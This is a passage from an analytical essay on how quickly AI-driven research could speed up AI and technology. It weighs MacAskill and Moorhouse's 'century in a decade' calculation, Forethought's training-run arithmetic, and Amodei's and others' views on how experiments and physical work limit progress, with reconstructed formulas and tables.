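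For now, part of the limit is how many AI agents a person can manage. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observes that one person can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people benefit from managing 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AIs that manage agents to have the same problem soon enough, but gives no evidence of where their limit would be.

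### Waiting for training runs

Some work has to happen in order, such as training a model, which adjusts the model's parameters many times, with each adjustment starting from the result of the last. More chips let a company run more experiments in parallel, but Trammell argues that only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten a given sequence of steps. A company also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions.

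Retraining barely changed Forethought's results over periods of four months and a year. It matters much more for a takeoff in days, which would end before a single three-month training run could finish.

Forethought answers that AI can use efficiency gains to shorten training runs and experiments. Suppose the first run takes 90 days, and AI makes training four times as efficient before each new run. The company can then make each run half as long as the last and still double the model's effective compute.

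| Run | Length | Effective compute, compared with the first run | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90 days | 1 time | 90 days |
| 2nd | 45 days | 2 times | 135 days |
| 3rd | 22.5 days | 4 times | 157.5 days |
| 5th | 5.6 days | 16 times | 174.4 days |
| 7th | 34 hours | 64 times | 178.6 days |
| 11th | 2 hours | 1,024 times | 179.9 days |

In this example, one GPT-sized jump takes almost six months, although the runs after the fifth take less than six days in total. AI would also have to find the last fourfold improvements within hours. If each run were only twice as efficient as the last and the company used the whole gain to shorten training, the models would not improve.

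A company could also improve finished models. Forethought cites an analysis of techniques such as better prompts, extra training and tools, which found that in a particular domain, a single technique often matched the gain from increasing training compute fivefold, and occasionally about a hundredfold. A fivefold increase is a little over two doublings, so a takeoff in days would need many such techniques that worked across domains and added to one another, and the analysis does not show that they would.

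### Gains on tasks that are easy to score

AI research could accelerate while AI improves mainly at research rather than at other work. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the growth of broad ability depends on how fast algorithms improve and what share of each improvement carries over to other work. Broad ability accelerates along with algorithms if that share stays constant, but not if it falls faster than algorithmic progress speeds up.

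They suggest this could happen if scaling were enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while a lack of data held it back elsewhere. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Narrow progress could still extend well beyond AI research, since much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems doing research inside a data centre could not produce broad superintelligence at all. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that an isolated AI would have only benchmarks to practise on. Its scores would improve more than its ability to run a company or design a better drone. Reed warns that some of his claims are flippant.

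Reed argues that even if future AI could learn from far less data, the relevant data for most tasks do not exist. The internet contains a lot of writing about how to run a company, but few records of the actual steps and their results. Programming is an exception because programmers' work is itself text. He compares training AI for most other jobs to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

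Simulations might fill the gap, but an AI that had never done a task would struggle to tell whether its simulation was accurate. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. This shows that a score can overstate useful ability, though training to raise the score may still add some. Reed also argues that some information exists only after people have reacted to a product or decision, so no simulator could produce it in advance.

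Reed's case is weakest against an AI that can learn on the job. People start unfamiliar jobs without data from them and learn as they go. An AI that did the same could share what it learned with every copy. Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop such a system, because they would have no realistic set of problems to test it on. But they could test it on unfamiliar games, programming languages and areas of mathematics, though nobody knows whether success there would carry over to business or politics. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that a narrow system might discover a way to learn efficiently while in use, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

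AI companies already sell models to businesses and can learn from that use when customers agree to share data. But many results take time. A company can't find out within a week whether a five-year business strategy works. If Reed is right that broad superintelligence depends on this kind of feedback, it could not emerge in days, even if algorithms improved that quickly.

### Friction

Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development, but thinks losses in the process will make progress look more linear than exponential. He calls this "lossy self-improvement." One loss arises because building a good model takes more than improving a single score. AI agents can already run experiments to reduce a small model's prediction errors, but the best human researchers have to make many ideas work together, and a change that improves one ability can damage another. Lambert says over 90% of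 the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance.

Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. As evidence, he repeats the statistic that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a poor measure of progress in AI, and estimates of r already account for the growing difficulty of research.

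Whether friction stops the acceleration depends on how it grows as a company adds AI researchers. If the company always wastes half of their work, progress is slower, but r is the same. If the wasted share rises with the number of researchers, each increase helps less, which lowers the effective λ and therefore r. Lambert argues that more agents produce more repetition, which is this second kind of loss, but he does not measure how quickly it grows.

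People also decide who gets the chips. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert argued that companies were unlikely to give AI researchers free use of computing power worth billions of dollars. He added that companies would make serving customers a far lower priority if more computing power for research produced extremely rapid progress, but he expected research's share of computing power to fall.

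The 100-fold rise OpenAI reported in internal coding's share of its research computing power does not test this prediction, because it shows only how OpenAI divides that power. Companies also face outside limits such as local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The cancellations slow the growth in chips but do not affect a loop that runs on chips a company already has.

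### Slower, stopped or not in days

Training time mainly rules out a takeoff in days from human level, unless AI can improve finished models enough to make full training runs unnecessary. It is a much weaker reason to rule out a takeoff over several months. Constant losses and managers' decisions slow the loop but don't stop it from accelerating, unless managers stop giving AI the chips.

A shortage of experiments could stop the acceleration if σ is below 1 and experiments do not get cheaper quickly enough. Limits on coordination could also stop it if the number of AI researchers grows faster than anyone learns to use them together, and better or faster researchers do not make up the difference. Narrow gains need not slow the loop, but they could keep it from producing an AI that far exceeds people at everything.

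Progress could still be much faster than before, even if it stopped accelerating. At σ = 0.8, with equal weights and Forethought's λ of 0.6, unlimited thinking on fixed chips would initially make software progress about five times as fast. The pace would then fall as ideas became harder to find.

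## The calculation behind a century of technology in a decade

Technology could advance much faster even if AI progress never accelerated, provided that AI added enough researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* turns this idea into a calculation with four premises:

1. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year.
2. AI eventually contributes as much to research as people do, a point that MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity.
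3. AI research effort keeps growing quickly for ten years after parity.
4. More research effort produces more technology, with roughly the returns it has had in the past.

The ten years start soon after parity, whenever that comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that new technology might lag a few years behind the research, which would delay the fast decade but not prevent it.

### Where 25-fold and 4% come from

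The figure for people comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who estimated that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this to 4%.

They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human workers needed to make the same contribution. Each year, running an AI of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper, and the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplying these gives their 25-fold annual growth.

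Their evidence for the tenfold fall in running costs is mainly a comparison of prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04 for the same number of tokens, or 500 times less. They also offer a theoretical reason. Each year, training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective training compute grows more than tenfold. If each doubling of effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability, running costs should also fall about tenfold a year.

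The theoretical reason is weaker than it looks. According to a note in the paper, a common rule for training language models implies that training has to become four times as efficient before a model can be half the size. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would then cut running costs only about threefold, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year. The price comparison also has problems. It uses only two models and one test, and part of the fall in price came from cheaper chips, which are already counted in the 2.5-fold growth in computing power.

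On the other hand, the 25-fold figure leaves out improvements made after a model's initial training. Anthropic informally estimated these added another threefold improvement a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold. The calculation also assumes that developers use every gain to run more copies, although they could run fewer, smarter ones where that worked better.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort. That ratio compares annual percentage increases, which are 2,400% for AI effort (25-fold growth a year) and 4% for human effort. The ratio is smaller if we compare doubling times. AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, so AI effort doubles roughly 80 times as often.

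Newer data broadly support the figures for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Its *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

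These chips also train models and run experiments, so the data support the 2.5-fold figure only if the share used for running AI stayed about the same. The threefold gain from algorithms is less settled, because Ho later estimated a tenfold gain across the whole development process. All these figures measure what goes into AI, not how much research AI does.

### The two cases after parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a conservative and an aggressive case for the ten years after parity.

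| Growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none | 2 times a year (1,000 times in total) |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times a year (10,000 times) | 5 times a year (10 million times) |
| Computing power for running AI | 2 times a year (1,000 times) | 2.5 times a year (10,000 times) |
| AI research effort | 5 times a year (10 million times) | 25 times a year (100 trillion times) |
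| Software feedback loop | no | yes |

The conservative case assumes that training runs have stopped growing because developers can't get enough power, and that AI research does not set off a software feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse think training runs could grow about 10,000-fold from their early-2025 size before reaching such limits. At 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years. Without growth in training compute, the current 25-fold rate would fall to about 7.5-fold. Slightly slower growth in algorithms and chips would bring it down to fivefold.

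One passage in the paper puts the low end of its range at a ten-billion-fold increase over ten years. The paper's table gives a ten-million-fold increase, and its calculation uses fivefold yearly growth, which matches the table.

The conservative case assumes that algorithmic efficiency rises 10,000-fold with no growth in training compute, which is not a conservative assumption. When MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast the next decade of AI progress, they assume that algorithms improve in step with training compute, so a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency comes with a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The huge supply of AI researchers in the conservative case might make up for the missing compute, even without a self-sustaining loop. But Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains depended on larger training runs, so the assumption needs more support than it gets.

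### From research effort to years of progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same kind of equation as Jones to technology as a whole, so progress again depends on how much research has accumulated. If researchers never duplicate one another's work, so that λ is 1, the result follows from adding up research effort:

1. Call the world's current research effort one unit a year.
2. If effort keeps growing by 4% a year, the next century supplies about 1,340 units.
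3. If effort instead rises steadily to 600 times its current level over ten years, that decade supplies about 940 units. At 4% growth, accumulating that much would take 91 years.
4. If effort rises ten-million-fold, the decade supplies about 6.2 million units, which would take 310 years at 4% growth.

Six million units equal only 310 years of research on the slower path because effort grows there too, by 4% a year. After three centuries of that growth, the world would be doing more than 100,000 times as much research each year as it does now.

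The general formula also allows for duplicated work. Suppose effort used to grow at a continuous rate g and then grows at rate k for D years. The number of years of progress at the old pace is:

N = ln[1 + (g/k)(e^(kλD) − 1)] / (λg)

This formula is a reconstruction, since MacAskill and Moorhouse solved their model numerically. It assumes technology was advancing at a steady percentage rate before effort sped up. The parameter β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, drops out because it affects both paths equally once progress is measured in years.

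The table uses g = 0.04 and D = 10.

| Rise in research effort over ten years | Years of progress if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.75 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 times | 91 | 71 | 45 |
| 1,000 times | 102 | 81 | 51 |
| 10,000 times | 152 | 126 | 83 |
| 10 million times (conservative) | 310 | 280 | 219 |
| 100 trillion times (aggressive) | 696 | 660 | 586 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in researchers makes research only about 30 times as fast. They suggest that λ might be closer to 1 for AI, citing a study by Ekerdt and Wu. The study attributes about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers to falling average ability as more people enter research, whereas adding copies of an AI would not lower average ability.

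With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, they find that the conservative case produces more than 300 years of progress, while the formula gives 280. The difference probably comes from the step size in their calculation, because running the same model in yearly steps, without updating the difficulty of research within each year, reproduces their result almost exactly.

They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires research effort to rise at least 600-fold. For technology to advance ten times as fast immediately, effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold, because some of the added research would duplicate other work. Effort would then have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up with the growing difficulty of research. Together, these increases multiply effort about 620-fold over ten years. Without the initial jump, they find that effort has to roughly double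 every year, growing about 1,000-fold over the decade. In the continuous formula, a full century of progress requires effort to grow about 2,700-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

The conservative case far exceeds all of these thresholds. Even if running costs fell only as quickly as the training rule in the paper's note implies, AI effort would grow about 3.2-fold a year, and the decade would still contain about 176 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise their requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment.

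### What counts as a century

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure progress by *total factor productivity*, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They assume it grows by 1.25% a year when research effort grows by 4%. A century at that rate raises productivity about 3.5-fold, so in their model "a century in a decade" means a 3.5-fold rise in ten years.

This is a reasonable way to compare paces, because inventions have no standard unit of measurement. But the same rise in productivity could come from very different technologies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill suggests imagining the technology one would expect in 2125 and supposing it all arrives by 2035. He adds that the fast decade would not contain exactly the same advances, because fields would speed up unevenly. For example, people might still not know which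 diet is best, since an ideal trial could take 70 years.

That makes the average hard to interpret. A burst of new theorems would be a large intellectual advance but might hardly change productivity for years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns in a note that one can't simply average progress across sectors, because a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as American agriculture did when machines replaced most farm workers. The model therefore supports a claim about productivity more directly than a claim that every kind of discovery expected by 2125 would arrive early.

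MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI might even bring a thousand years of progress in a decade. With λ at 0.75 in the formula, research effort would have to grow about 100-fold every year for ten years to achieve that, compared with 25-fold in the aggressive case.

### Whether AI copies add up like researchers

The model extends the past relationship between researchers and technology to a much larger and faster increase in research effort, where the same equation may not hold. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. In the conservative case, research effort rises ten-million-fold in 10 years.

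They also test Phil Trammell's suggestion that each increase in the number of researchers might help less than the last. In this version, the pace of technology rises with the logarithm of research effort, so every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace. They leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which makes this version more favourable to fast progress.

After a ten-million-fold rise in effort, productivity in this version grows by about 19.6% a year, compared with 1.5% at the start. They say this is close enough to a tenfold speed-up that the case "no longer seems clear." Growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade, and the ten years together produce about 70 years' worth of progress in the conservative case and about 130 in the aggressive one. Both totals would be lower if the calculation again included the growing difficulty of research. The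 choice between two curves that look alike over the historical range therefore affects the result more than most of the growth figures do.

The result also depends on what counts as human research effort. The 25-fold figure for AI includes its chips and better algorithms, but the 4% figure for people leaves out better computers, instruments and software. Nobody has measured how fast human effort grew with these tools included. If it grew by 10% a year, to take an illustrative figure, each increase in effort produced less progress than the model assumes. The conservative case would then produce about 124 years of progress instead of 280, which is still more than a century.

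The most basic question is whether a million copies of an AI would do as much research as a million researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is reasonable to assume that research effort rises in proportion to the number of copies, but allow that others may disagree. They add that smarter AI could be worth far more than extra copies. Their example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world," tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players.

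The example also weakens their baseline, because it supports Tadepalli's objection that many ordinary researchers may not match a single outstanding one. If so, counting copies would underestimate the progress from smarter AI and overestimate the progress from more AI of the same kind. The method would be most reliable for AI that is already as good as the best human researchers.

### What parity has to mean

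MacAskill and Moorhouse describe parity both as the point where AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would, and as the point where AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires. The first could come much earlier. An AI that was very good at some tasks but unable to do others might double the output of science, but adding more copies would soon stop helping, because people would still have to do the remaining tasks.

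The argument needs the second kind of parity, and "almost all" may not be enough. Suppose people still have to do a fixed share of all research work, and nothing else can replace it. If they do only that share, and AI does the rest instantly from the first day, total effort rises by the amounts below. The last column uses λ = 0.75 and assumes the number of human researchers keeps growing by 4% a year.

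| Share of research that still needs people | Largest rise in effort from AI | Years of progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 26 |
| 10% | 10 times | 36 |
| 1% | 100 times | 83 |

By this calculation, even 1% is enough to prevent a century of progress in a decade, however many copies of the AI there are. The test is severe because it assumes that every project needs the same mixture of tasks. In practice, research would shift towards questions AI could answer alone, and AI would probably learn to do more of the remaining tasks during the decade. But the calculation shows that the result depends less on how fast AI effort grows than on how completely AI can replace researchers.

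The evidence for parity is thinner than the evidence on chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely mainly on benchmarks. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but 18 months later the best models outscored experts who had PhDs or were studying for them. OpenAI's o3 solved about 72% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, AI matched human experts when both had about four hours or less.

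These results show rapid improvement at well-defined tasks that a computer or answer key can score. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that getting from high scores to an AI that can do research by itself will take much more work. The updated web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that high scores on GPQA do not mean AI is close to replacing researchers who have PhDs. It also changes one description of when AI might match the best human researchers from "the coming years" to the coming decade or two.

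Some of the evidence has grown stronger since 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated from a trend in which the length of machine-learning tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months. They concluded that AI might automate many month-long tasks within three to six years. METR's later estimate of the doubling time is considerably shorter, at 131 days. That estimate still comes mostly from software and research tasks with clear goals, so it is better evidence that AI will take over a large share of research than that it will take over the last 1%.

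### Whether the growth would last ten years

The calculation also requires growth to continue for a decade after parity, and it multiplies separate trends as though they were independent. The trends affect one another, so a slowdown in one could spread to the others. If better algorithms stopped making AI more useful, investors would have less reason to pay for chips, and if companies bought fewer chips, researchers would have less computing power to find better algorithms.

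Chips alone could supply much of the required growth. If algorithms stopped improving at parity but computing power for running AI doubled every year, research effort would rise about 1,000-fold in a decade, enough for 81 years of progress with λ at 0.75. The conclusion therefore depends less on algorithms than it first appears, but it depends heavily on the supply of chips.

Doubling every year for ten years is a demanding assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.35-fold a year, or about 20-fold over a decade. Spending on chips for running AI would have to rise about 50-fold to supply the rest, or less if companies moved chips from training to running AI. The conservative case also assumes that a power shortage stops training runs from growing, but that companies still find enough power for 1,000 times as much computing elsewhere.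 They could use more efficient chips and spread the work over many sites, which is harder with a single training run, but total demand for power would still grow enormously.

So far, power has not stopped the expansion. The record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This trend is evidence that growth will continue over the next few years, but it provides little evidence about a decade that might start in the 2030s, when the industry would be much larger.

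The updated web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also notes signs that making initial training runs larger improves models less than it used to. More of the recent gains have come from training models to reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect these gains to slow eventually too, in line with the computing power available for training.

People who accept the trends still disagree about how much to trust them. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion* argues that explosive progress follows if trends continue at anything like current rates, and gives about 60% odds of growth on the scale that MacAskill and Moorhouse or *AI 2027* describe. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, do not share many of his views. He trusts detailed reasoning about particular trends more than they do, because he thinks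 it gave better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI.

Much slower growth in research effort would rule out a century of progress in a decade, even if the growth didn't stop. With λ at 0.75, the formula gives about 36 years of progress in the decade if total research effort grows by 50% a year after parity, and about 19 years if it grows by 24% a year, a hundredth of the current percentage growth in AI effort. In their summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual, which may be right if business as usual means no speed-up at all.

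## How far abundant thinking can replace experiments and physical work

Besides thinking, research needs laboratories, people or machines to handle materials, and time for cells to grow or patients to recover. The calculation behind a century in a decade counts only the thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises this objection itself. If AI adds thinking faster than the world adds laboratories, each extra AI researcher achieves less. Some experiments, such as drug trials, also have to run one after another, however many researchers there are.

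### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Amodei runs Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience. The five to ten years begin when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This AI has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people which experiments to do.

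He lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that far more computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
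- **Human constraints.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** For example, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Because of these limits, Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within seconds or days. He finds it equally implausible that AI would add very little, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster. He expects most of the limits to loosen over time. For example, AI could develop cell cultures that replace some animal experiments, or design instruments that collect the missing data.

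His estimate of a tenfold speed-up depends on how often biologists make major discoveries. He guesses that they make about one a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. Genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines are two of his examples. He thinks that adding many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because the same few people tend to make them, often with little money and years after they first became possible. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

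Amodei's main example of a late discovery is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, developed about 25 years after biologists first noticed the bacterial system behind it. They saw the system's repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but an experiment confirmed only in 2007 that these form part of an immune system. Smarter researchers might well have guessed this sooner, since an important clue came from comparing DNA sequences already in databases. They would still have needed experiments to confirm the guess and turn the system into a tool.

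Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten. The average pace in the second case is at least as fast, so his doubt is about the delay before results arrive. Experiments and new instruments take time and need several rounds of improvement, but much of this work can be done in parallel.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a speed-up similar to Amodei's by adding up research effort, while Amodei relies on AI having better ideas in a field full of slow experiments. If Amodei is right that a few brilliant discoveries drive progress, counting copies of an AI is a poor way to predict progress.

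### Fields that need no laboratory

One reply to the experiment objection is that the century of progress is an average across fields, so fields that need few experiments could make up for slow ones. Mathematics already offers some evidence of this. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) examines what would limit science if reasoning became abundant. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that mathematics is changing first because a computer can both propose an answer and check it.

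One of DeBardeleben's examples is the search for the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of connections and any two points are within a limited number of steps. A public table tracks the records for 126 versions of this problem. In 2026, up to 7 October, contributors replaced 192 records, improving 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben warns that the table's history is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused the increase in new records. He also describes OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, which an unreleased model wrote after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 open problems. Many of the proofs have versions that a computer can check, but the others may contain errors, and reviewing them is now the slow step.

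Suppose, for illustration, that fields that hardly need experiments, such as mathematics and software, account for a fifth of technological progress, and that everything else continues at its old pace. These fields would have to advance 46 times as fast as before for the average across all technology to be ten times as fast. Over a decade, that would be 460 years of progress at the old pace. Even if the other fields sped up fivefold, these would still have to advance 30 times as fast. A century of progress in a decade therefore requires a large speed-up in experimental fields too, unless most progress can come from fields that hardly need experiments.

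### Choosing better experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI would make much better use of each experiment. If laboratories were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing experiments and analysing the results. Companies would also have strong reasons to buy more equipment and move people into laboratory work.

Drug trials show how much AI could gain by choosing experiments better. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so even if AI always chose drugs that worked, the same number of trials would produce only about ten times as many successful drugs, although those drugs might also be better.

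Better drugs could also shorten trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs help only a little, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. He expects a very effective drug to take about a year from start to finish. A decade would then allow about ten rounds of trials, each designed using results from the last, which is enough for the "few tries" he thinks most treatments need.

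The COVID vaccines could be tested unusually quickly because the virus was spreading so widely that enough unvaccinated participants caught it within months. Treatments for ageing would be among the slowest to test. Amodei suggests that medicine could double the human lifespan within his five to ten years, but concedes that people may not know by then whether it has. He hopes for biological markers of ageing that would give quicker results. Researchers could test a marker against decades of existing health records, but only a long trial could show whether a drug that improves the marker also makes people live longer.

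A shortage of instruments may limit materials research. DeBardeleben imagines AI systems searching for a material that can survive an extreme environment. The systems propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to narrow them to 40. The research programme chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Better reasoning makes those two more likely to be good candidates, but it doesn't increase the number the laboratory can test.

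AI is also not yet good at making such choices. DeBardeleben cites a test of how well language models rank scientific hypotheses, in which even the better method was far from reliable. He adds that thousands of plausible candidates may all depend on the same mistaken assumption, so laboratories should reserve some capacity for experiments that could expose it.

### Simulations and old data

AI could avoid some experiments by simulating them or by learning more from existing results. For example, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that these would in some ways have taken experimenters millions of years of work. They expect simulation to help in biochemistry, materials science, robotics and even the social sciences.

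AlphaFold could do this because its developers trained it on protein structures that experimenters had spent about fifty years collecting. Few fields have such a large and consistent collection. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) point out in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* that published biology often leaves out failed experiments and details of the methods used in successful ones. AI can learn a great deal from incomplete records, but it cannot recover unrecorded details such as temperatures or doses.

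Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. No analysis of older data could have settled whether it existed, because earlier accelerators had not produced enough of the right collisions. The data came from the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, took about 14 years from approving the collider to sending the first beam around it. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better than today's without such data, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

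DeBardeleben agrees that better AI would also make it easier to check results and build accurate simulations, but replies that no model has access to a measurement nobody has made. People also need new measurements to learn where a simulation's predictions can be trusted. A simulation can therefore replace many experiments on materials similar to those already tested, but far fewer on something completely new.

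### What AI has done for laboratory science

Hebenstreit and colleagues used 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications to estimate how much AI could speed up biomedical research. They estimated that current AI could double the speed of both thinking and physical work, and that far more capable AI could make thinking 100 times as fast and physical work 25 times as fast.

They applied these figures to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes that nobody can speed up.

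| Speed of thinking | Speed of physical work | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 36 months | none |
| 2 times | 2 times | 19.5 months | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | Normal | 12.2 months | 3 times |
| 100 times | 2 times | 7.7 months | 4.7 times |
| 100 times | 25 times | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Extremely fast thinking makes the project only three times as fast if the laboratory works at its usual speed. A tenfold speed-up also needs automated laboratories, and waiting for biological processes then takes up three of the remaining 3.6 months.

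The table may be too optimistic, because it counts ethics approval and publication as thinking that AI could speed up 100-fold. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. If that didn't change, the shortest version of the project would take about five to eight months instead of 3.6. But institutions could remove much of this waiting. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round.

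The largest reported speed-ups also come from favourable cases. One automated chemistry laboratory did 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as the estimate for manual work, partly by handling 16 samples at once. This helps a project that needs many similar experiments, but no single reaction finishes sooner. A protein engineering project that used AI and automation took six months, including shipping delays, compared with six to twelve months by the usual methods. Its researchers thought continuous operation might cut the six months to one or two weeks.

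Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the largest speed-ups to projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought the 100-fold figure was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same of the figures for generating hypotheses and doing experiments. The survey was tiny, and none of the researchers had worked with AI as capable as the one in the question, but they did know where the time in their own projects had gone. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time.

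Some laboratory results are encouraging. Google's Co-Scientist, in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, suggested new uses for existing drugs and new targets for treatment. Human experts chose which proposals to test, and researchers tested them in the laboratory. Another company reported that AI helped it get from initial discovery to a drug candidate for lung fibrosis in 18 months, instead of at least five or six years, but this covers only the work before human trials.

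80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a study of a much wider group of scientists. Those who used AI published about 30% more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who did not, and their papers were, if anything, slightly better. These figures predate much more capable models, and the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. 80,000 Hours expects a technology explosion, but it also thinks that AI scientists without robots would quickly be held back by their inability to do physical work.

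### How much substitution a century needs

MacAskill and Moorhouse add a further tenfold rise in research effort to allow for experiments and equipment. The formula behind this allowance gives thinking a weight of 70%, roughly labour's share of research spending, and physical inputs a weight of 30%. If physical inputs stay fixed, an immediate tenfold rise in the pace of technology requires about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times, a 3.7-fold increase.

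To keep up that pace, thinking would then have to grow by about 57% a year instead of 40%. Over ten years, the larger jump and the faster growth together multiply the amount of thinking required by about 12, so if the formula is right, the tenfold allowance is roughly right too. Under the same formula, the conservative case would still produce about 170 years of progress in the decade.

That formula puts no ceiling on research effort because it assumes that σ, which measures how well thinking can replace physical inputs, is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of physical inputs caps research effort, just as a fixed supply of chips can cap AI research.

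This is an independent calculation, not one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's. One unit is the world's current research effort in a year. If AI supplies unlimited thinking from the first day, but fixed physical inputs cap effort at 16 units a year, a decade supplies 160 units. Accumulating that much would take about 50 years if effort grew by 4% a year as usual. A century of ordinary growth supplies about 1,340 units, so fitting it into a decade needs a cap of about 134 units a year.

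The table shows what this implies for σ if thinking and physical inputs have equal weights. As before, λ measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work, with 1 meaning no duplication.

| σ | Cap on research effort | Years of progress in a decade if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 15 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 50 | 41 |
| 0.876 | 134 times | 100 | 85 |
| 0.889 | 254 times | 116 | 100 |
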